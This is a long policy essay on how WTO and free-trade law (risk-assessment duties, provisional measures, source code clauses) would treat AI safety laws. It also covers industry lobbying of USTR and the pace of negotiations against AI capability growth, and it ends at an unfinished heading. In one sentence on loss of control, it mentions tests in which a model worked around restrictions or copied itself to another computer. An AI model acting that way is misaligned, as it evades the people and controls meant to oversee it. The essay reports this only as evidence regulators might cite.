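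The wording of the risk-assessment duty would also affect the result. For contaminants in food, the agreement requires governments to evaluate the "potential" for harm, which the judges in the beef case interpreted as a possibility. For animal and plant diseases, it requires them to evaluate the "likelihood" of spread, which the judges in a later case about Australian restrictions on salmon interpreted as a probability. A regulator can use tests to show that a model has the potential to help a terrorist, but it would struggle to estimate how likely an attack is, because that depends on people it knows little about. If negotiators used the word "likelihood" in a similar duty for AI, many precautions could become indefensible.

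Loss of control would be the hardest danger to assess under either wording. Researchers disagree about how well laboratory studies and theory predict what a more capable system would do. A regulator could cite tests in which a model worked around restrictions or copied itself to another computer. But the regulator would still have to connect that behaviour to serious harm outside the laboratory, as the Europeans had to connect cancer studies to residues in meat.

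The food agreement allows temporary measures against dangers like this. When scientific evidence is insufficient, a government may adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has. It must then seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time. WTO judges have interpreted "insufficient" to mean that the available evidence does not permit an adequate risk assessment. Ordinary scientific disagreement or a government's wish for more certainty is not enough. Evidence about the newest AI models would often be insufficient in this sense, because a developer may finish a model before anyone outside the company has studied it.

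Provisional rules also suit AI models. A government could block a new model for six months while its laboratory tested it, then lift the restriction, renew it or make it permanent depending on the results. The hypothetical law is similarly easier to defend than a ban because the test it requires produces the missing evidence. A government that never ran the tests, or renewed the restriction for years without examining anything, would lose the protection given to provisional rules.

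Under the food agreement, a government may choose how much risk to tolerate, including none, and may set rules stricter than an international standard if it has scientific grounds. The Appellate Body recognised the same freedom to choose a level of risk outside food safety when it upheld a French ban on asbestos in 2001. Canada argued that workers could handle asbestos safely under controls. France wanted to eliminate the risk, and the judges agreed that controlled use would not do so. A government that refuses to accept even a small risk of an engineered pandemic could make the same argument against a developer that offers to monitor suspicious users.

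The evidence in the asbestos case was much stronger, however, because doctors had documented thousands of deaths. A government can choose its level of protection, but it must still show that there is a risk. It should also be consistent. A country would have trouble explaining why it tolerated no risk from foreign chatbots but let domestic companies sell specialised software for designing viruses without any checks.

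A country that loses a trade dispute can still keep the disputed measure. After the beef ruling, the United States won the right to withdraw trade benefits worth $116.8 million a year and imposed tariffs on European goods from 1999. The Europeans kept the ban for years despite the tariffs, commissioned new studies, and eventually settled by admitting more beef from untreated cattle. A large economy could keep a disputed AI law too, but a small one might be unable to afford the tariffs.

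### What source code clauses protect

The foreign company's best argument may come from the source code clauses in trade agreements outside the WTO. Companies want these clauses because a government might pass their source code, the instructions that programmers write, to a local competitor. The second part of the invented law requires developers to open their code before release, which is almost exactly what the clauses prohibit.

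Whether a clause applies depends on where the developer is from. The Trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP) protects software that belongs to a person or company from another member country. The United States and China are not members, so an American developer could not use it directly to complain about a Japanese law. But a separate 2019 US–Japan agreement has its own source code clause, and the USMCA gives American developers similar protection in Canada and Mexico.

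| Agreement | What a government may not demand as a condition of sale | Algorithms | Weights | What a regulator may still demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Changes to the code that make it comply with the law; source code of software for critical infrastructure |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code, and algorithms expressed in it | Covered | Not mentioned | Code and algorithms for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or proceeding |
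| EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement | Source code, which the text does not define | Unclear | Unclear | Targeted and proportionate access for legitimate policy aims |

Under the CPTPP, which negotiators finished before chatbots became common, a government can order a company to change its code to comply with the law, but it has no general right to inspect the code first. The agreement's source code protections exclude critical infrastructure, which would help a government that wanted to inspect a model running a power grid. A chatbot with millions of users is more likely to count as mass-market software, which the protections cover, though the agreement does not define the term.

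The USMCA protects algorithms as well as code, but it also allows governments more access. A regulator or court may require a company to make both available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. If Canada passed the invented law, it would argue that each test before release was a specific examination of one model. The United States would reply that a demand on every developer is a general condition of sale, which the clause forbids. Both readings are reasonable. Canada could improve its chances by replacing the automatic duty to open the code with a power for the regulator to request a particular model's code, with written reasons.

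EDRi makes a similar criticism of the EU's agreement with Singapore. The text does not define source code, so it is unclear whether the clause covers machine learning models, algorithms or training data. The requirement that access be proportionate and targeted could also let a company delay an investigation by disputing the scope of each request. EDRi wants future agreements to drop any restriction on what public authorities may demand. That would remove the uncertainty, but also a protection that companies value when they sell in countries whose governments they do not trust. The United States stopped supporting source code rules in WTO talks in 2023.

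None of the three texts mentions weights. Weights are numbers that a computer sets during training, so on an ordinary reading they are not source code, which programmers write. The phrase "algorithms expressed in source code" doesn't fit them well either, because what a model learns in training is not in the code. A regulator could therefore argue that it may demand the weights even where it may not demand the code. The company would answer that the clause is meant to protect valuable secrets, that its weights are worth far more than its code, and that the two together make up its software. No public record shows a panel deciding the question, so a government that wanted to be sure would have to write the answer into the treaty.

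A test for dangerous capabilities does not depend much on reading code. The laboratory needs to question the model, give it tools, and preferably try a version without safeguards. The developer can provide all of this on its own computers without revealing any code. Ko notes that even a regulator with the source code or the parameters would find it very hard to work out why a model made a particular decision. Code might still be useful for confirming that the model customers use is the one that passed the test, or for investigating an accident. Because these purposes are specific, the USMCA exception covers them more clearly.

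The EU has tried to keep the power to inspect AI models under its own law while promising other countries not to demand source code. In the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021), the law professor Kristina Irion warned that these positions conflicted, particularly in the WTO talks on electronic commerce. The EU has still sought more access. In March 2026, *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described draft rules that would let the European Commission inspect general-purpose models, including their source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The AI Act's wider enforcement system took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). If a trading partner argued that the source code promise barred these inspections, the EU would have to show that they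 fell within the promise's exceptions.

The same clause may be more restrictive for countries without an AI law. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* argues that the India–EU agreement allows access to code mainly after something has gone wrong, which could leave India unable to audit European AI systems in advance. The clause binds the EU as well, but the EU already has inspection powers under the AI Act. The difference is partly one of timing, because the EU knew which powers it wanted to keep when it negotiated, while India had to guess which ones it would later need. India's agreement with the United Kingdom explicitly leaves room for holding algorithms to account.

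### China's complaint about the AI Act

The closest real parallel to the invented case is an exchange in Geneva over the EU's AI Act. The TBT Agreement requires governments to notify other members of many draft technical regulations and give them time to comment. The EU notified its draft in November 2021. In March 2022 China raised a specific trade concern, which is a complaint made in committee and not a formal dispute. China said the definition of an AI system was too broad and asked the EU to remove the requirement that national authorities have access to source code.

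The EU defended both. It said the definition built on the OECD's and left room for future technology. It also said authorities would have to make a reasoned request for source code, and that they needed access to check whether high-risk systems complied. In the EU's view, this balanced intellectual property against safety and was consistent with its international commitments.

Ko recounts that China also objected in 2022 to a requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete", which it considered unrealistic for machine learning. In November 2022 and again in 2023, China asked about conformity assessment and whether the fines were proportionate. The EU replied that the fines were modelled on earlier laws such as its data protection regulation. China did not take the matter to a panel.

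China has since complained about related EU laws. In June 2023 it raised a new concern about draft cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements (WTO, *New Specific Trade Concerns*, 2023). Three years later it criticised a revised EU Cybersecurity Act in the WTO's services council, objecting to the EU identifying risky countries on "non-technical" grounds in 18 sectors (Kanth, *WTO: China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). A frontier safety law that singled out models from particular countries would probably meet the same complaint. The TBT Committee has also discussed AI outside of disputes, and scheduled a session on international AI standards for November 2025 (SUFE, *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade*, 2025).

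Supporters say these committees improve rules while governments can still change them. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, points out that officials were already discussing national AI rules in the TBT Committee while the WTO's wider digital talks focused on electronic commerce. The procedure takes little effort, and members use it often. By late 2024 they had raised 846 specific trade concerns under the TBT Agreement, compared with 11 disputes. By mid-2025 roughly 50 concerns had dealt with digital products, out of more than 500 notified measures. China and the EU, which agree on little about AI, had to discuss particular sentences in a law.

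The rule on training data supports this view. The final AI Act requires only that data be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". This change improved the law, since no company can guarantee that billions of documents contain no mistakes. China's objection may have contributed, but European companies and lawmakers had their own reasons to want a rule that developers could obey. The minutes are little help in separating these influences, because they record questions and answers but little technical debate, and governments settle many concerns in private.

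The same procedure can put pressure on a government to weaken a useful rule. A regulator that proposes access to source code must explain the proposal to foreign trade officials, but it faces no equivalent complaint if it leaves access out. Over time, this could make officials cautious about proposing powers that only matter in rare emergencies. The final AI Act restricts access to source code more than the draft did. Authorities may demand it only after testing and other checks have failed to establish whether a high-risk system complies.

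Trade policy seems to have put pressure on the AI Act in another way too. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, a news report based on internal documents that Irion obtained, describes several requests from the Commission's trade department to the department drafting the law. It attributes the limits on access to source code to a digital trade agreement. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access*, from November 2024, confirms that the trade department commented on the law. The Commission withheld some documents because disclosing them might weaken its position in trade talks. The decision does not reveal what the trade department asked for or whether it succeeded.

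If the news report is right, existing treaty promises influenced the law before China objected to it. That is more concerning than the committee exchange, in which the EU listened to an objection, rejected much of it and explained why. An objection in committee has no legal force, whereas officials who have signed a source code clause must advise their colleagues to obey it. A government planning to inspect frontier models therefore has more reason to check its draft trade agreements than to worry about complaints in Geneva.

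The invented law might never reach the TBT Committee, because the foreign company sells a service. Under the GATS, a government must publish relevant laws and inform the services council of important changes at least once a year, but it has no general duty to invite comments on a draft. Ko warns that a notification limited to the goods side of an AI law could hide much of its effect on trade. The EU avoided this problem by notifying its whole draft. A country that did the same would get outside criticism of its test methods, but with some delay. If a dangerous model were about to appear, the TBT Agreement would let the country act at once and notify other members immediately afterwards.

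## Who shapes the trade agenda on AI?

Trade ministries set the trade agenda on AI, and they consult exporters more than anyone else. Trade agreements can still cover safety, but officials tend to see safety rules as a cost to companies or a difference between markets. Political leaders can also change the agenda quickly. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting digital trade rules that the technology industry wanted, and since 2025 it has promoted them again.

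### Advisers and confidential drafts

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States, where researchers and campaigners have used public-records law to obtain officials' emails. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) negotiates the country's trade agreements, and a 1974 law gives it private-sector advisers. They are meant to ensure that trade policy and negotiating aims "adequately reflect U.S. commercial and economic interests", according to USTR's *Notice of Continuation and Request for Applications* (2026). The 15 industry committees have up to 50 members each and meet about six times a year. The government relies on them for advice on "key objectives and bargaining positions", according to the International Trade Administration's *Industry Trade Advisory Center*.

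One of the committees covers the digital economy. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Charter of the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Digital Economy* (2026), its members give detailed advice on trade barriers and negotiations, and each represents the company or organisation that sponsors them. An engineer sponsored by their employer would represent its interests even if they privately feared that its models could help terrorists.

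Members sign a non-disclosure agreement, which lets officials show them confidential material, including draft texts. The public usually sees an agreement only after negotiators have finished it. The committees can also meet in private when disclosure would "seriously compromise" the development of US trade policy, according to the charter of the consumer goods committee (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). Secrecy makes sense for tariffs, because a government that published the lowest offer it would accept would get no better one. It is harder to defend for a clause on testing AI models. An outside expert might notice that the wording would block a useful test, but by then correcting it would mean reopening the whole deal.

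Labour unions and non-profits may apply to join the industry committees. An AI safety group would have to show that it trades internationally, or that its members trade or have a "demonstrated interest in international trade". The government also considers whether applicants can help advance the "America First Trade Policy". Environmental groups have better access, because a separate committee advises on trade and the environment, while AI safety has no such committee. The members USTR names in its *Trade and Environment Policy Advisory Committee (TEPAC)* include two animal welfare organisations alongside steel, cattle and logging associations. Siegel (2026) reported in *Climate voices join federal trade advisory panel* that the appointees announced in May 2026 included supporters of a fee on polluting imports.

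Other governments choose their advisers differently and do not always include technology companies. Canada's committee on economic relations with the United States has 24 members, drawn largely from politics and from older industries such as cars and natural resources. In BetaKit's *Canada's new US economic advisory committee draws backlash from tech leaders*, a technology association complains that the government left its sector out, but nobody in the dispute was asking for a seat for AI safety.

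### A yearly list of foreign barriers

USTR must send the president and Congress a report on foreign trade barriers, the National Trade Estimate, by 31 March each year. Officials prepare it with US embassies and other agencies, and ask the public for comments. *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), published by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, says the 2026 edition covers 63 trading partners and drew 167 submissions. One came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for technology companies. CCIA (2026) identified 516 existing or proposed digital barriers in 61 countries.

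Listing a law in the report has no legal effect, but it can matter in negotiations. The Trump administration has cited the barriers in these reports to justify tariffs and used the research to prepare for talks with individual countries. A government that wants lower tariffs therefore has reason to look at what USTR says about its AI laws.

The 2026 edition treats the EU's AI Act as a trade barrier, as the 2025 edition did. *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026), from the US consumer group Public Citizen, reports that the new edition also criticises AI policies in five other jurisdictions. Most of those complaints concern support for local industry. For example, USTR objects to Japan's subsidies for buying AI data centre chips and accuses South Korea of shutting American companies out of AI infrastructure contracts. The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital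 Barriers* (2026) describes a new section on a May 2025 tender for advanced chips. A country could settle these ordinary trade disputes without weakening any safety rule.

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the largest models. The trade report is meant to describe obstacles to US exports, so it is a poor place to weigh those duties against the harm they might prevent. Some companies' allies would remove much more than the parts that concern frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics told USTR in a submission that the AI Act and several other EU laws each cost, or would probably cost, major US technology firms more than $100 million a year in direct compliance.

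Public Citizen has tried to measure how closely the government follows such requests by sorting hundreds of pages of industry comments by country and policy and comparing them with the 2026 report. It found that USTR had criticised digital policies in 76 countries, up from 65 a year earlier. For Pakistan, Public Citizen's *Map* (2026) matches five policy areas in the report to complaints from six lobby groups. This overlap doesn't prove that the comments caused the criticism. USTR asks companies for complaints, and US embassies would have noticed many of the same laws anyway.

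The 2024 edition is a better test, because companies were still complaining but the government had changed its position. The Biden administration removed many long-standing objections to foreign digital rules from that report. Katherine Tai, then the trade representative, said that each government has a "sovereign right to govern in the public interest", as quoted in WTTL's *USTR National Trade Estimate Report Released* (2024). Industry supplies most of the material for the report, but the administration in office decides how much of it to adopt.

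### The reversal of October 2023

Tai's office had already made a larger change at the WTO. About 90 members were negotiating rules on electronic commerce, and the United States had proposed that governments let data cross borders and not require local storage or demand companies' source code. On 24 October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for those proposals but stayed in the talks. USTR (2023) explained that many countries were rethinking their approach to data and source code, and that the United States wanted to leave "enough policy space for those debates to unfold".

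The statement did not mention AI, but its reasoning applies well to frontier models. A government that doesn't yet know what it needs to inspect should be careful about agreeing to limits on inspection. The withdrawal had limited legal effect, however, because it did not change the source code clauses in existing agreements such as the USMCA.

Democrats disagreed about the decision. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants tighter rules for large technology companies, welcomed it and said Tai was rejecting lobbyists' efforts to use trade deals to thwart regulation, according to Reuters. Nearly 90 members of Congress and dozens of civil society groups supported the rethink, by Public Citizen's count. But Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for trade, called the decision a "win for China", according to the law firm Wiley's *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade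 Talks*.

Business groups objected strongly. CCIA (2023) described the proposals as core trade rules, one of which the United States had followed for 25 years. Two weeks later, a group of associations wrote to the White House that forced disclosure of source code enables "malicious cyberactivity" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO*, 2023). This safety argument is fair, because a regulator's copy of a developer's code would be an attractive target for thieves. But it is a better argument for secure inspection on the developer's own computers than for a ban on inspection.

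Opponents also said that USTR had ignored Congress. *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Congress had approved these objectives, by 385 to 41 in the House. But the House was voting on the whole USMCA, including the labour provisions that many Democrats had demanded, so the result is weak evidence of what members thought about source code.

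The Trump administration restored many of the missing complaints in the 2025 barriers report and added new ones in 2026. Promises to protect source code have featured prominently in its recent tariff deals. In April 2026 the current trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said he preferred to negotiate over foreign digital rules and taxes but had other "tools at our disposal", according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative* (2026). Velliet (2026) describes this pressure as part of a wider campaign to deregulate technology in the United States and Europe. The American Prospect reports that several governments have since retreated on digital rules or taxes. According to Public Citizen, nearly every major industry group asked USTR to keep the digital trade chapter intact in the USMCA review.

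### The Trade and Technology Council

In 2021, the United States and the EU also set up the Trade and Technology Council, a forum that did not negotiate market access. It was meant to help ministers and officials coordinate on subjects such as export controls, technical standards and AI. Meltzer saw it as a place to test forms of AI cooperation that trade agreements could later adopt.

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council's first substantial product on AI was a joint roadmap in December 2022. Officials planned to agree on terms, cooperate on international standards, collect tools for measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy, and track existing and emerging risks. In May 2023 they published a list of 65 shared terms and gave more attention to generative AI (systems that produce text or images). The list is a modest step, but shared terms are necessary for comparable tests.

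At the last ministerial meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, the two sides updated the list of terms and set up a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute on topics including benchmarks and potential risks. This brought the council closer to frontier safety than most trade bodies. None of it was binding, and neither side had to change a law.

In September 2024 USTR asked the public what the council's trade working group should do next. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* complained that the council had avoided contentious laws, including the AI Act, for the sake of cooperation. The association wanted the council to address the "harms" of "premature and overreaching regulations". It objected to broad definitions of high-risk AI, unclear divisions of responsibility between developers and users, and fines of up to 7 per cent of global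 turnover. It also wanted the two governments to discuss the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which covers some of the most serious AI risks.

CCIA's other main request, that the two sides prepare for mutual recognition of AI assessments, was more helpful. CCIA expected this recognition to require a shared view of what counts as safe or secure AI. Meltzer proposed something similar, but CCIA combined its request with a call for lighter rules.

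The council never took up either request. Donald Trump won the presidential election two weeks after CCIA filed its comments, and his administration did not convene another ministerial meeting. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, concludes that the council and the earlier talks on a transatlantic trade agreement both ended in failure "after reams of meetings". By April 2026, Greer was discussing the EU's competition law for digital platforms with the European Commission. The work on measuring models did not depend on trade officials and could continue in the international network of AI institutes, to which both sides belong.

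### How strong is the evidence of industry influence?

The most detailed study is *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (2023), by the sociologist Wendy Li. Li worked in USTR's office from 2015 to 2017, scheduling meetings for its general counsel. For the study, she interviewed 33 trade professionals, obtained emails between officials and lobbyists, and did six months of fieldwork in Washington, as David Dayen recounts in The American Prospect.

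In the early 2010s, film studios, music labels and software companies had the most influence on US digital trade policy. They wanted online platforms to be responsible for pirated material that users posted. The platforms formed their own association, joined older business groups that negotiators already knew, and hired former officials as lobbyists. They argued that limits on the movement of data were barriers much like tariffs. As officials accepted this argument, digital trade moved from the negotiators who handled intellectual property to those who handled services.

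The US International Trade Commission, which negotiators rely on for economic analysis, raised its estimate of how much digital trade would add to growth. Much of the data came from technology companies, which then cited the results to negotiators. The Trans-Pacific Partnership included the industry's approach, and the USMCA went further. Li found emails in which lobbyists and negotiators exchanged suggestions on the USMCA's wording.

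Li's main conclusion is that the industry succeeded by changing what officials thought the public interest was. Once a negotiator sees a rule on algorithms as a trade barrier, nobody needs to argue that profits matter more than safety. Jonathan McHale's career shows how close trade officials and the industry can become. As a USTR official in 2013, McHale was unsure how trade policy should treat data. He is now CCIA's vice president for digital trade and praised the 2026 barriers report on its behalf.

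The study provides strong evidence of how influence works, but weaker evidence of how much it changes a treaty. Li examined one country, mostly before chatbots became common, and nobody can observe what negotiators would have written in the USMCA without the lobbying. The platforms also displaced another industry's agenda, so the earlier rules were hardly neutral. Li told Dayen that such capture can change, though reversing it would be an "uphill battle".

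Emails from the Biden years support both parts of that judgement. In February 2022 a senior trade official's staff asked a Google employee who had once worked for USTR for an "off-the-record" talk about strategy for a new Indo-Pacific agreement, according to *Big Tech's Big Con*, from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Despite this easy access to officials, the same administration dropped the digital rules that Google's industry wanted twenty months after that request.

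A newer set of emails covers the first two months of Trump's second term. Before South Korean trade ministers visited in February 2025, CCIA asked USTR to put an issue on the agenda and to tell it afterwards what the governments had discussed. Another official moved a meeting with Amazon forward so she could hold it before flying to South Korea. USTR staff also sought the industry's help by asking its groups for position papers, as Public Citizen's *New FOIA Disclosure Reveals Cozy Relationship* describes. Public Citizen requested only communications with technology companies and their associations, so the emails cannot show whether unions or safety researchers got similar treatment.

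American lobbying doesn't explain every clause on AI. Jones (2024), in *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade*, coded the digital provisions of 12 agreements from 2019 to 2023 by subject and by how binding they are. The paper traces a wave of new rules to Singapore, which negotiated most of the early AI clauses without the United States. Lobbying also differs between countries. Lee and Stuckatz (2023), in *Mobilization and Strategies*, compared disclosure records on the USMCA and found that trade associations and in-house lobbyists played a larger role in Canada than in the United States, even within the same industry.

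### Is safety excluded or only outranked?

Trade policy has included non-commercial aims before, when people outside the ministries had the power to insist on them. Unions and environmental groups fought the North American Free Trade Agreement in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration added side agreements on labour and the environment. In 2007 Democrats in the House of Representatives made enforceable labour and environmental rules a condition of supporting new trade agreements. They used their votes again in 2019 to get stronger labour enforcement into the USMCA, and companies had not asked for most of these changes.

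Once such aims are part of trade policy, officials often defend them in commercial terms. The 2026 barriers report criticises countries that fail to ban imports made with forced labour, arguing that these unfairly cheap goods may displace American exports. It also objects that illegal mining undercuts US companies that obey environmental and labour laws. When USTR asked for comments, it invited complaints about weak environmental laws that benefit foreign producers, according to Mondaq's *USTR Provides an Opportunity to Submit Comments on the Foreign Trade Barriers*.

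By the same reasoning, a country could treat another's lax AI regulation as a trade barrier. If one country required developers to spend months testing a model for dangerous abilities and another did not, the first could complain that its companies faced unfair competition. The United States would have trouble making that case while its own federal government relies on voluntary commitments. The argument also would not apply to some of the worst dangers, such as a government secretly training a model for cyberattacks, because that would not undercut other companies' prices.

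Moving AI safety to another forum would not free it from lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study of the industry's influence on AI regulation in general, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found former policymakers taking jobs at leading AI companies and officials owning shares in companies they regulated, as summarised in TUN's *Study*. Trade talks differ mainly in that outsiders can respond only later. The European Parliament debated amendments to the AI Act in public, while a safety researcher may first read a trade clause after governments have agreed on it.

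Commercial framing therefore mostly makes safety a lower priority than market access rather than excluding it, and the effect varies by task. Common test methods and recognition of foreign audits save exporters money, so companies have reasons to ask for them. But few exporters would ask for a rule that could stop the release of their own model. Such a rule would need support from legislators, as labour rights did, and legislators now have less leverage. The Biden administration believed its Indo-Pacific agreement did not need approval from Congress. Under Trump, Congress did not see the terms of recent trade deals until the administration announced that the deals were complete, according to Melinda St. Louis of Public Citizen.

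## Can trade negotiations keep pace with AI?

Trade negotiations are too slow to set rules for particular AI systems. WTO members took almost 24 years to bring an agreement on fishing subsidies into force, and a group of 66 of them has spent nearly eight years on digital trade rules that do not yet apply. If AI keeps improving at its recent rate, models at the end of a two-year negotiation will be able to complete software tasks about a hundred times longer than they could at the start. Governments have faster methods, but most save time by leaving out some countries or relying on promises that nobody can enforce.

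### Nearly eight years on electronic commerce

On 25 January 2019 a group of WTO members announced that they would negotiate rules on electronic commerce. According to Kanth, the United States had pressed for the initiative at a ministerial conference just over a year earlier. In July 2024 the three governments leading the talks, Australia, Japan and Singapore, published a text they called "stabilised". Grieger (2024), writing for the European Parliament's research service, suggests that they avoided the word "final" because nine of the 91 participants could not support the text. The United States, Brazil and Indonesia were among the nine, according to the WTO's *Joint Statement Initiative on Electronic Commerce* (2024).

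The negotiators dropped the two subjects that matter most to AI companies, cross-border data flows and source code. The United States had stopped supporting rules on both in October 2023. Most of the remaining provisions cover the mechanics of selling online, such as electronic signatures, customs forms and spam. The delay may have helped AI safety somewhat. If the participants had finished in 2022, they might well have included a source code clause, and dozens of governments would have accepted limits on inspecting software just before frontier models came into wide use.

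The talks were almost four years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT and continued for another 20 months, but none of the agreement's 38 articles mentions AI. The full text is in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). In the preamble, the parties recognise the importance of "safe and responsible" digital technologies. They also promise to try to keep goods and some services safe for online customers and to cooperate against malicious code. Officials could discuss a dangerous model under either promise, but neither requires anyone to test one.

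After the participants agreed on the text, they spent 20 months trying to make it part of WTO law, which needs every member's consent. They asked for that consent in February 2025, but seven members raised objections or reservations, according to IISD (2025). They asked again that December, without success. On 28 March 2026, at a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 66 members decided to go ahead without the others' consent. These 66 account for about 70 per cent of world trade, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026).

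The agreement will enter into force once 45 members have accepted it. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so 18 others would be enough. The participants are aiming for mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026). That schedule looks tight for some of them. Switzerland's Federal Council, for example, opened a public consultation in October 2026 that runs until 28 January 2027. Developing countries may also wait up to seven years to apply the provisions they find difficult, so some obligations might not apply until 2034, fifteen years after the talks began.

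### The ban on digital duties

The same conference in Yaoundé ended WTO members' 1998 ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. Members had to renew the ban regularly, usually at a ministerial conference. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) recounts that it lapsed in 1999 and 2003, but only because those conferences failed for other reasons. As digital trade grew, several developing countries began to worry about lost tariff revenue. In 2024 members agreed that the ban would expire by the end of March 2026.

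At the WTO ministerial in Yaoundé, the United States wanted to extend the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions until the end of 2030, to give companies some predictability. Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years. Brazil urged caution partly because of AI and 3D printing, and argued that a shorter extension would let governments reassess as technology changed, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. The speed of AI made agreement harder here, because a government that cannot predict the technology has good reason to prefer a shorter commitment than companies want for planning.

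Members did not find a compromise, and the ban on digital duties lapsed. They had made a plan for WTO reform conditional on a deal about these duties, so they did not adopt the plan either. "We ran out of time," the conference's chair said, as quoted in *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Junio, 2026).

Türkiye dropped its objection in May, but USTR had said that the US compromise offer would end with that month's meeting of the General Council, the body that runs the WTO between ministerial conferences. In September it was still unclear whether the United States would accept two years, according to TWN. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the October meeting ended without a decision. Norway's ambassador said that month that the WTO's negotiations were stuck, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026).

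The lapse does not itself create any tariffs, and charging duty on a download is difficult. But members disagreed only about how long to keep a rule most of them wanted, and eight months later they still had not agreed.

### Twenty-four years on fish

WTO ministers launched talks on fishing subsidies in Doha in November 2001. Members adopted an agreement in June 2022, and it entered into force in September 2025, after two-thirds had accepted it. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for unregulated fishing on the high seas, and for fishing depleted stocks without efforts to restore them.

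Members postponed the harder rules, which would limit the subsidies that help fleets grow too large and overfish more generally. They still have not agreed on these rules, and in Yaoundé they promised only to keep negotiating, according to IISD. The existing agreement will end in September 2029 unless members finish the rules or decide to keep it anyway.

| Measure | Talks began | Text agreed | In force | Total time |
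|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries subsidies agreement | November 2001 | June 2022 | September 2025 | Almost 24 years |
| Agreement on Electronic Commerce | January 2019 | July 2024 | Mid-2027 (target) | About eight and a half years |
| Digital Economy Partnership Agreement | May 2019 | June 2020 | January 2021, for two of three founders | 20 months |
| Joint statement on digital duties | After Yaoundé, March 2026 | May 2026 | 8 May 2026 | About six weeks |

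These four cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that the pace of negotiations depends more on the number of governments involved than on the difficulty of the subject. The electronic commerce group lost 20 months over legal status, which technical complexity does not explain. Another group, which now has 129 members, has an agreement on making investment easier. Reportedly, 165 of the WTO's 166 members support adding it to WTO law, but India is blocking it.

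### A hundredfold in two years

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It records how long skilled people take to do each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

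If the length of tasks that AI models can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow roughly 100-fold during a two-year negotiation. Models that could do 27-hour tasks when the talks opened would be succeeded by models that could do 2,700-hour tasks when the talks ended, which is more than a year of full-time work. Task length would grow about eighteenfold in the roughly 15 months between the Yaoundé conference and the target date for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce.

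The growth rate is fairly certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A doubling time 10 per cent longer or shorter would make the two-year increase 67-fold or 170-fold, respectively. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

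Past data cannot settle whether the trend will last. METR's tasks also favour work that a computer can check. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model that can complete tasks a hundred times longer is also not necessarily a hundred times more dangerous. It might become dangerous suddenly, by learning the one step in making a pathogen that had stopped amateurs, or its extra abilities might be harmless.

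A treaty should not define which models it covers by what current models can do. Suppose negotiators decided in December 2026 that strict testing should apply to any model that can complete a 40-hour task, a little beyond the best public models. At the rate of progress METR has measured, public models would reach that level in about two months. By the time the parties signed, the definition would cover models that everyone considered ordinary, and inspectors would spend their time on the wrong ones.

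Other promises go out of date much more slowly. A duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours, or to keep a contact point open at night, does not depend on how capable models are. General wording can also last. Governments wrote the 1998 ban before film streaming existed, and many of them later applied it to films without changing its wording. But members never agreed on whether it covered the film itself or only its transmission, and Indonesia took the narrower view when it created a tariff category for some digital goods. A general promise about "safe" AI could also last through decades of progress, with similar disputes over its meaning.

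### Faster ways to make and change rules

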